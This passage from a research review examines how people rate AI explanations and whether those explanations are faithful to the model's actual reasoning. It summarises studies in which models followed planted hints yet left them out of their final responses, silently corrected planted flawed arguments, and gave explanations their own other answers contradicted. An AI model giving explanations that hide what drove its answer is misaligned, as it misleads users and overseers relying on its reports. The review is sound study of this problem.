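Without explanations, participants asked to predict the last-word model's answers gave the true answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question. They did much better with explanations, but which method worked best depended on the model. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have preferred integrated gradients, but plain gradients worked better for the last-word model, by a statistically significant 11 points.

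In another experiment, participants used highlights from two models to choose the better one. When one model was accurate and the other followed the last-word rule, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. González and colleagues suggest that participants could no longer rely on their beliefs because both models behaved more or less sensibly.

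These experiments measured predictions and choices, not ratings, but they suggest a problem with ratings of perceived consistency. A rater may feel that an explanation shows how the model reached its answer because the rater would have given the same answer. Psychologists have found that time pressure strengthens belief bias, so the risk is probably greatest among crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast.

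### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) collected direct ratings of explanations from 136 participants. They read passages with questions and judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing the proportion. Some groups saw highlighted words as the explanation, others saw a short text, and two saw no explanation. People had produced some of the explanations and machines the others, but the researchers presented all of them as the AI's. After each answer, participants rated the explanation's quality and helpfulness on five-point scales, using a helpfulness item from Schuff and colleagues.

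Participants rated explanations of correct answers higher for quality and helpfulness. They also judged correct answers more quickly and with less effort. The table gives the chi-square statistics for answer correctness and explanation type. A larger value is stronger evidence of an effect, after allowing for the number of groups compared.

| Format | Rating | Answer correctness | Kind of explanation |
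|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Quality | 100.73 | 5.08 |
| Highlights | Helpfulness | 73.62 | 14.80 |
| Text | Quality | 47.55 | 0.31 |
| Text | Helpfulness | 44.76 | 0.15 |

All four effects of correctness are highly significant, but the kind of explanation had a significant effect only on the helpfulness of highlights. Pafla and colleagues conclude that correctness influenced the ratings more than the explanations did, but the statistics don't establish this. The test for correctness was much more sensitive, because each person rated explanations of both right and wrong answers, while a different group of about 15 people rated each kind of explanation. Chi-square also doesn't measure the size of a difference in rating points, and the kind of explanation could matter a lot, since highlights made by people scored 1.2 points higher for helpfulness than those from integrated gradients.

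The results don't show that the answer's correctness biased ratings of the explanation either, because every explanation supported its answer, right or wrong, and a careful reader should think less of an argument for something false. The human-written explanations for wrong answers came from people who had misunderstood the passage. For the machine-written ones, the researchers told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. They recommend that future studies also pair good explanations with wrong answers and bad explanations with right ones.

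*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of contamination. The researchers gave systems that answer questions about images each image either in colour or in greyscale, while participants always saw it in colour. They kept only cases in which a system was right with colour and wrong without it. Of the 160 participants, half saw answers with explanations and half saw answers alone.

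One question was whether a picture contained more large, yellow, shiny objects than metal things. Given the greyscale image, a system answered yes and explained that there was one large yellow cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. This explanation is grammatical but bad, because it supports the opposite answer.

Participants also rated the explanations of wrong answers as less fluent. Average fluency fell by between 0.50 and 1.25 points on a five-point scale, depending on the system and dataset. An automatic measure of similarity to human-written explanations fell by at most 0.02, so the wording probably hadn't changed much. The texts did differ, and some explanations of wrong answers may have been clumsier. But a wrong answer doesn't itself make a sentence less fluent, so part of the drop probably reflects the raters' opinion of the answer.

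### Errors planted in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied both the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the answer. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts were correct, meaning that they matched the label in an existing dataset, and half were not.

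The researchers began with reasoning that two models and human annotators had checked for errors. They then planted one of three flaws in some of it:

- **Omission:** they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a step to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with the rest.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

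Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

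Participants who noticed a planted error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who missed it gave 4.08 and 3.12, almost the same as for error-free reasoning. Participants missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust in 27.5% of omission trials, compared with 14.5% of contradiction trials and 13.0% of hallucination trials. The exact figure for omissions is uncertain, though it is the highest of the three either way, because the paper also reports rates of 42% for correct verdicts and 35% for incorrect ones, which can't average 27.5%.

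People who see no error naturally rate the reasoning as if it had none. Park and colleagues point out that they did not assign people to notice or miss errors, so the comparison doesn't show that agreement made anyone less attentive. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they weren't wrong to accept the reasoning.

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. This too can be explained at least partly without bias, because someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has a good reason not to trust the system with similar cases. When the reasoning had no errors, an incorrect verdict lowered average agreement from 5.86 to 2.54 and trust from 4.45 to 1.97.

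The error reports are more revealing when separated by verdict.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported more errors when the verdict was incorrect, whether or not the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. Subtracting the rate for error-free reasoning from the rate for each error type helps show whether participants also became better at finding errors. The result is 51 percentage points with correct verdicts and 55 with incorrect ones for contradictions, 47 and 51 for hallucinations, and 27 and 21 for omissions. Each percentage is based on an average of only about 100 people, so these gaps between correct and incorrect verdicts are too small to mean much.

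So a wrong verdict seems mainly to have made participants more willing to say that something was wrong with the reasoning. There is little sign here of the selective scrutiny that might explain the logic experiments, where disbelief made people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

The texts again differed, because the researchers wrote separate reasoning for each verdict. Reasoning that reaches a bad moral judgement must go wrong somewhere, even if it has no missing steps, contradictions or fabrications. For example, it might give too much weight to a minor consideration. So although the result looks like contamination, some of the 27% who reported an error in supposedly error-free reasoning may have been right.

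### From explanation to perceived correctness

The same data allow a rough test of whether the explanation influences ratings of the answer, since agreement with a verdict is close to perceived correctness. When the verdict was correct, contradictory reasoning lowered agreement from 5.86 to 4.62. When it was incorrect, agreement was 2.54 with error-free reasoning and 2.45 with contradictory reasoning. The quality of the reasoning therefore affected agreement mainly when the verdict was correct.

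Confident wording didn't raise participants' agreement either. When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "without doubt" to some of the reasoning, average agreement was 3.78, compared with 3.85 for the neutral wording. But participants reported errors less often with the confident wording, in 40.5% of cases instead of 47.0%.

In the image study, explanations had almost no effect on whether people accepted wrong answers. Participants marked 99 of 1,279 wrong answers as correct without an explanation and 86 of 1,279 with one. For right answers, acceptance rose slightly with explanations, from 88% to 92%. But participants who saw explanations rated the system's overall competence and its ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials more highly, even when its answers were wrong and they knew it. Sieker and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. That description is fair for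 colour, because the systems had received no colour information, but less clearly so for shapes, which are still visible in greyscale.

Participants in the study by Pafla and colleagues were much easier to mislead. They accepted 515 of 544 correct answers but also 261 of 544 wrong ones. People who saw no explanations judged the answers about as accurately overall, so the explanations may not have misled them, but this is weak evidence because half the answers were wrong. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept every answer, they judge more of the right answers correctly and fewer of the wrong ones, and the two changes can cancel out.

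How much an explanation affects perceived correctness probably depends on whether people can check the answer without it. People can count the yellow objects in a picture themselves, whereas raters in the 2022 study had little besides the explanation to judge the answer by.

### Experts and lay raters

Raters with more knowledge might judge content separately from style. In a small 2025 study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked nine experts and eleven lay people to rate explanations of an AI's predictions about loans and diabetes. Some explanations were fixed templates filled in with data, and a language model wrote the others from the same information. Here, an explanation was factually correct if it was accurate and grounded in the data shown, whether or not the AI's prediction was right.

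| Rating (1 to 5) | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts found the language model's explanations more useful but less accurate. Lay raters also found them more useful and rated them slightly higher for accuracy, but the difference in accuracy ratings wasn't statistically significant.

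Feustel and colleagues interpret this as experts being more critical of the language model, but the two groups gave its explanations almost the same average for accuracy, 3.82 and 3.79. Experts rated the templates almost a point higher than lay raters did. Perhaps experts recognised that the stiff wording was accurate, while lay raters found it hard to follow and marked it down. Experts were clearly harsher on the language model only for explanations of how much each input had contributed to the prediction, which they rated 2.35 for accuracy and lay raters rated 3.29. The model had sometimes misread which way the bars in a chart pointed, and experts may have been more likely to notice.

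Lay raters gave the language model a lead of 1.45 points for usefulness but only 0.20 for accuracy. This suggests that even lay raters partly separated the two, since carrying their preference for fluent text over to every item would have given the model a large lead in accuracy too. The evidence is weak, because agreement on factual correctness was close to zero in both groups (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay raters), even among the three people in each group who agreed most, and a technical fault kept some participants from seeing the charts.

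### Separating contamination from a worse explanation

Suppose explanation A accompanies a right answer and explanation B a wrong one. The difference in their ratings has two parts:

total difference = [rating of A if believed right − rating of B if believed right] + [rating of B if believed right − rating of B if believed wrong]

"Believed" refers to the rater's opinion of the answer. The first part compares two explanations under the same belief, so it reflects the difference between the explanations. The second compares the same explanation under two beliefs, so it reflects the effect of belief. If people who believe A's answer rate A 4.5 and people who reject B's answer rate B 3.0, the total difference is 1.5. If people who believe B's answer would rate B 3.8, then 0.7 of the difference comes from the explanations and 0.8 from belief.

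The decisive test would therefore compare people who see the same answer and explanation but who, before reading the explanation, had different beliefs about whether the answer was right. None of these studies did this. Pafla and colleagues could compare participants who accepted a wrong answer with those who rejected it, but the explanation itself may have persuaded those who accepted it.

The 2022 study kept the explanation and replaced the answer with a random one. This is not an adequate substitute, because an explanation can fit one answer and not another.

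Doubting an answer can sometimes make a person's rating of the explanation more accurate. They may read the explanation more carefully and lower their rating because they find a real flaw that a believer would miss. Asking raters to point out the flaw would help to distinguish this from a general dislike of wrong answers.

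## Does perceived consistency show how the model really reasoned?

Raters judge consistency without seeing the model's computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgements of explanations measure plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

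They reject comparisons with human-made references for a similar reason. A reference reflects how people think the model should reason, but a test of faithfulness must also work when the model reasons badly.

The argument applies more strongly to high ratings than to low ones. If an explanation supports one answer and the model gives another, a reader can see that something is missing. Raters in the 2022 study evidently noticed this when they gave low consistency scores to random answers paired with relevant facts. But an explanation with no visible gap may still be unfaithful. Schuff and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that explanations were faithful.

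### Predicting the model's other answers

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions (counterfactuals).

For example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and its facts were right, so a rater could easily have given it a high consistency score.

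Chen and colleagues defined two measures, using only the counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = counterfactuals where the model answers as the reader inferred / all counterfactuals used

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these counterfactuals

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. The counterfactual questions are whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and owls can fly, and whether bats can swim. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question is excluded. A reader would infer "yes" to the other four. If the model says yes for sparrows and owls but no for penguins and ostriches, two of the four answers match the reader's inferences, so precision is 0.5.

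One of the researchers' options for measuring generality uses the similarity between each pair of questions. Similarity is the number of words the two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Penguins fly" and "sparrows fly" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Every other pair has the same similarity, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Four questions about birds of prey would get the same score, although they cover a narrower range of birds. Another option compares numerical representations of the questions' meanings and might capture that difference.

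Readers use their own general knowledge to make these inferences. If the model didn't classify penguins as birds, its answer would fit its explanation but still lower precision. So the measure reflects differences in knowledge as well as unfaithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' task performance as a measure of faithfulness, but this test differs because readers predict the model's answers rather than the right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar test, in which people reproduce a model's decision from its input and explanation, among existing approaches to measuring faithfulness.

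### Convincing explanations and correct predictions

On a set of yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards, even though only explanations written first could have influenced the answer.

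People also rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and logical coherence. The Pearson correlation between plausibility and precision, calculated across four explanations for each question and then averaged over questions, was +0.012, compared with +0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain a gap this large. Even if the precision scores had a reliability of only 0.2, correcting for error in both measures would raise the correlation to only about 0.04.

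The narrow range of explanations is a better reason for caution. All four came from two related models with similar average precision. When the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Readers would probably find many of those explanations implausible too, so including them might have produced a clear correlation. The correlation depends on which explanations people see, as it did for utility and consistency in the 2022 study. Plausibility is also different from perceived consistency, so the result is only indirect evidence about the consistency item.

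Longer outputs are harder to test because a model can write many acceptable summaries of one article. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small pieces of information and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo, which did the splitting, was right 96% of the time for news but 57% for medicine, so the medical figures are less reliable.

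The high precision for news doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations helped. Even without an explanation from the model, most people would expect a summary to mention an article's main event. Showing that the explanations helped requires comparing predictions made with and without them.

### Explanations that do improve predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made that comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their questions came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. For most of them, the counterfactual was a similar case from the same data, such as a patient who differed in at most two characteristics. Five other language models predicted the answer to the counterfactual, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

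NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 0.09 / 0.30 of the errors, so NSG is 30%. The actual NSG values ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues also cite Hong and Roth (2026), who found positive results using counterfactuals written by language models.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle is easy to understand, so a rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

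The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, or series of related models. This is close to the imagined swap in which an explanation stays plausible while the system behind it changes. The table shows NSG for the original and replacement explanations.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
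|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model, which had no access to how the first one reached its answer. This may be because the models reason alike, or because any sensible reason for an answer helps to predict similar cases. Raters would have little chance of telling the two kinds of explanation apart, and the small advantage of the model's own explanation might not show up in their consistency scores.

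This study used language models instead of people as predictors. In the earlier work by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's inferences from explanations matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's. That makes the substitution reasonable, but it doesn't show that people would gain as much from these explanations.

### Influences that the explanation omits

Another approach is to introduce a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young examined only the 10,276 cases where the hint switched the model's answer to the suggested one.

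The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the researcher detects an acknowledgement. The overall rate was 69.7% when one language model judged the reasoning, but 82.6% when Young combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models.

A rater who sees only the final response will usually see no sign that a hint decided the answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint, though a short final response may just leave out most of the reasoning.

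Mayne and colleagues point out that tests of this kind stop working as models become better at resisting hints, because there are fewer influenced answers to examine. Researchers can also edit the written reasoning, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and check whether the answer changes. Sun found the results of these two approaches "related but asymmetric", so passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

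### Are faithful models more accurate?

Correctness, whether perceived or actual, doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the example of a question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can recall the term "appeal to ignorance", so any chain of deductions it presents may have played no part. They recommend assessing whether the reasoning is faithful and its steps are valid, instead of relying on accuracy alone.

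Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested the connection with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They first recorded a model's normal reasoning and answer. Then they gave it the same problem again, but placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful on that problem if it met three conditions:

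1. In the normal output, the reasoning and any explanation support the final answer, or the model openly justifies a change of position.
2. The same is true of the output that follows the planted argument.
3. The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful by this standard. The most common failure was inconsistency after the planted argument. For example, a model might continue the flawed reasoning and then give the right answer without explaining the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Inconsistency was much rarer in normal outputs, so readers would seldom see this kind of failure in ordinary use, even in models that often fail the test.

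Accuracy and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.090 after the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.141 to 0.312, so the data are compatible with both no association and a moderate positive one.

The test's design may also weaken the association. A model that follows the planted argument to its conclusion can count as faithful, but its answer will be wrong. The test counts a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the argument and returns to its original answer, because this fails the third condition. If accurate models do this more often, the test will underestimate their faithfulness.

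Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without planting an argument. They used a language model to identify which earlier steps logically support each step and the final answer. They then measured how much the model's prediction of each step depended on its supporting steps and how much it depended on the others:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / (dependence on supporting steps + dependence on other steps)

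The table compares Qwen3-30B's wrong and right answers on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that each require several facts, using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when scores tend to be higher for wrong answers and 0 when neither group tends to score higher.

| Measure | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness of the whole response | 0.188 | 0.147 | −0.181 |
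| Unfaithfulness of the final answer | −0.124 | −0.121 | 0.253 |
| Final answer's dependence on supporting steps | 0.525 | 0.254 | 0.417 |

Neither measure of unfaithfulness is consistently associated with correctness, which agrees with Han and colleagues' result. Wrong answers, however, are consistently associated with greater dependence on the supporting steps, which is the faithful kind of dependence. Perhaps the model can answer easy questions with little help from its written steps but needs them for hard ones, where it makes more mistakes. The association between wrong answers and dependence was weaker in the other models tested.

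One component of a score can be associated with correctness even when the score itself is not. Suppose right answers have a dependence of 8 on supporting steps and 2 on other steps, while wrong answers have 16 and 4. Dependence on supporting steps is twice as high for wrong answers, but unfaithfulness is 0.2 in both groups (2/10 and 4/20).

The two studies also compare different things. Han and colleagues asked whether models that are more accurate on a task are also more faithful on it, while Liu and colleagues compared a single model's right and wrong answers. A pattern among one model's answers may not appear when averages are compared across models and tasks.

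Which answers are measured also matters. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) points out that measuring faithfulness only on correct answers changes the sample and can therefore change the overall rate. Suppose two models are each faithful in 50% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones. If the first gets 80% of questions right and the second gets 50%, their overall faithfulness is 56% and 65% respectively. Measured only on right answers, it is 50% for both.

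RFEval has some of this selection built in, because it excludes problems where the planted argument supports the conclusion the model had already reached. In true-or-false tasks, the model's original reasoning reached the right conclusion on almost all the remaining problems.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer association with the model's uncertainty. In every model and dataset, final answers with higher unfaithfulness scores tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations from 0.330 to 0.796. This may partly reflect how the measure works, since extra steps can do little to change an answer that is already almost certain. Either way, the association doesn't help a rater who sees only a confidently worded explanation.

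### What the consistency item is good for

An explanation can be faithful and still fail to explain anything to its reader. As Chen and colleagues note, a model's numerical weights describe its computation perfectly, but people can't use them to predict its answers. The consistency item can detect this failure because it records whether readers feel they understand the process. If a faithful explanation gets low ratings, its designers know they need to present it better.

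That feeling may also affect whether people accept a system. Schuff and colleagues argue that people won't use explanations they dislike, even helpful ones, and cite research linking acceptance of AI to perceived utility and trustworthiness. That research isn't directly about perceived consistency, so the effect of this feeling on acceptance is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

Automatic tests can't simply replace the consistency item, partly because they have their own problems. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep predicting the same sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses it. This makes it hard to interpret tests that remove words and check whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for measuring degrees of faithfulness,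 since no explanation other than the full computation is likely to be faithful in every case.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of its reasoning. A doctor can check the evidence for a diagnosis without knowing whether the model relied on it. But they also maintain that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strong for the doctor, who can verify the evidence independently, but it is right for someone checking whether a model discriminates, who needs to know what actually caused the decision.

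For the same reason, researchers should report the item as perceived consistency, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that case.

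## Does an explanation rated useful actually help?

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone notice that an answer is wrong. To find out whether it actually helped, and not just whether people felt helped, researchers have to compare what people do when they see the explanation with what they do when they see a different one or none.

They usually measure one or more of four things:

- **Accuracy:** how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.
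- **False acceptances:** how often people accept wrong answers.
- **Error location:** whether people can point to the step where the reasoning goes wrong.
- **Time:** how long people take. This is the hardest to interpret, because a slow reader may be confused or may be checking carefully.

If false acceptances and false rejections are both shares of all the answers, then:

accuracy = 1 − false acceptances − false rejections

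overestimation = false acceptances − false rejections

### Early studies

In 2020, Schuff and colleagues divided 40 participants among four conditions. Each participant saw 25 HotpotQA questions with answers and explanations from one of four sources: the existing system, a version with discarding, a version with the training penalty, or the human reference. Compared with the existing system, accuracy was 9.17 percentage points higher with discarding and 10.79 points higher with the training penalty. False acceptances were 9.25 points lower with discarding and 6.43 points lower with the training penalty.

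Discarding helped people reject wrong answers, and the penalty also helped them accept right ones. Overestimation fell from 2.93% to −6.40% with discarding and to 0.87% with the penalty. By the formulas above, false rejections rose by only 0.08 points with discarding but fell by 4.37 points with the penalty.

These differences are uncertain because each condition had only about ten people. The systems also gave different answers, and a system that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. Participants rated each explanation's helpfulness, but the researchers compared the automatic scores, including LocA, only with accuracy, errors and time, so they left open whether the explanations people rated helpful were the ones that helped.

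A larger study also found a modest benefit. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked 354 people to judge whether answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 67.5% without explanations and 70.2% with highlights that linked the question to the relevant sentence. Even with the highlights, people caught only 49.7% of the wrong answers.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared ratings with performance. Participants judged from photographs of food whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it either with photographs of four similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The 65 participants who received explanations saw each kind for half of the 24 questions.

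| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Preferred overall | 37% | 63% |
| Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the ingredient lists but made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. If the AI was right 75% of the time, as in a companion experiment, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists.

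People who saw the AI's explanations rated it as more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%).

Preferences also depended on the task. In the companion experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own. This time 62% preferred the similar plates, although accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more thought, so people who were free to ignore them followed the AI.

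### Useful to whom, and for what?

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022), "downstream" refers to the performance of another model, not a person, so the study does not settle whether explanations rated useful help people. Two versions of the language model GPT-2 wrote explanations for possible answers to commonsense questions, and another model, BERT, used these explanations to choose an answer. Three of the authors rated the explanations.

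Raters judged 28.5% of the first version's explanations to be valid reasoning, but only 10.7% of the second's. BERT's accuracy was nearly the same with either, at 46.0% and 46.8%. The raters assessed qualities such as grammar, factual correctness and validity, but not usefulness. Their ratings did reflect a larger difference in accuracy. They judged 49.0% of human-written explanations valid, and BERT reached 94.5% accuracy with those. But some of the human explanations only state that an option is incorrect, which gives BERT the answer without a reason.

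Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found closer agreement between how useful people found the reasons and how much the reasons helped models. People found machine-written reasons less useful than crowdworkers' reasons, and the machine-written ones were also less valuable for training a model. Neither study tested whether the reasons helped people.

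Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, did test this, although they measured help with answering a question, not with checking a system's answer. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a reason written by a language model, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer of five people and sorted the reasons into three groups:

- **Useful:** the answer was wrong before and right afterwards.
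- **Not useful:** the answer was wrong afterwards, whatever it had been before.
- **Unsure:** the answer was right both times.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, 17.8% of the reasons were classed as useful, 35.0% as not useful and 47.2% as unsure. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15.3% were classed as useful, 54.9% as not useful and 29.9% as unsure.

The rates of useful reasons are low partly because people often already knew the answer. On the yes-or-no questions, the first answer was wrong in at most 52.8% of cases (17.8% + 35.0%), so at least a third of those wrong answers became right. By the same calculation, at least a fifth did on the science questions. However, the reasons may not have caused all of these corrections, because no comparison group answered twice without a reason, and changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always makes it right.

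Whether the model answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its explanation helped. People also rated the explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factual validity and new information. These ratings were not much better predictors, and no single property or pair was enough to identify the useful explanations.

### Six layouts for the same reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied whether the layout of a model's reasoning helps people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats:

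- **Standard I/O:** the model answers directly, with no request for reasoning.
- **Zero-shot chain of thought:** the model works step by step without examples. This is the plain format.
- **Self-consistency:** the model produces several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
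- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model adapts a general template from similar problems.

Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, so that differences in answer accuracy would not affect the comparison. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning for nine of these problems.

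Each of the 50 participants worked on three problems of one type and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. For the first problem, they identified important steps and changes of approach. For the second, they looked for errors, which only some of the formats contained. For the third, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it, and how easy it was to understand. Finally, they chose the format they found most helpful overall for evaluating AI outputs.

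| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Error located | Reliance (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Self-consistency | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
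| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 3.54 | 3.08 |

A false alarm is a case where the reasoning was sound but the participant reported an error or could not tell whether there was one. The figures for locating errors include only cases where the reasoning was flawed and the participant named a step.

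More people chose Plan-and-Solve than any other format, but they found the faulty step far more often in the plain format. They noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, between 92% and 96% of the time.

The raw counts support the difference in error location between the plain format and Plan-and-Solve much better than the difference in false alarms. By Fisher's exact test (a new calculation), a gap in error location at least this large would occur about 0.4% of the time if the format made no difference. For false alarms, the figure is about 42%. The test is only approximate here because the same people saw both formats, and this is one of fifteen possible pairs. The lead in popularity is also small, at 13 votes to 11.

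The plain format also scored highest for reliance and ease of understanding, so these ratings agreed with behaviour about the best format. Agreement was weak among the other formats. Across all six, the rank correlation with error location was 0.49 for ease of understanding, 0.14 for reliance and 0.06 for overall choice. With so few formats, all three correlations could be due to chance.

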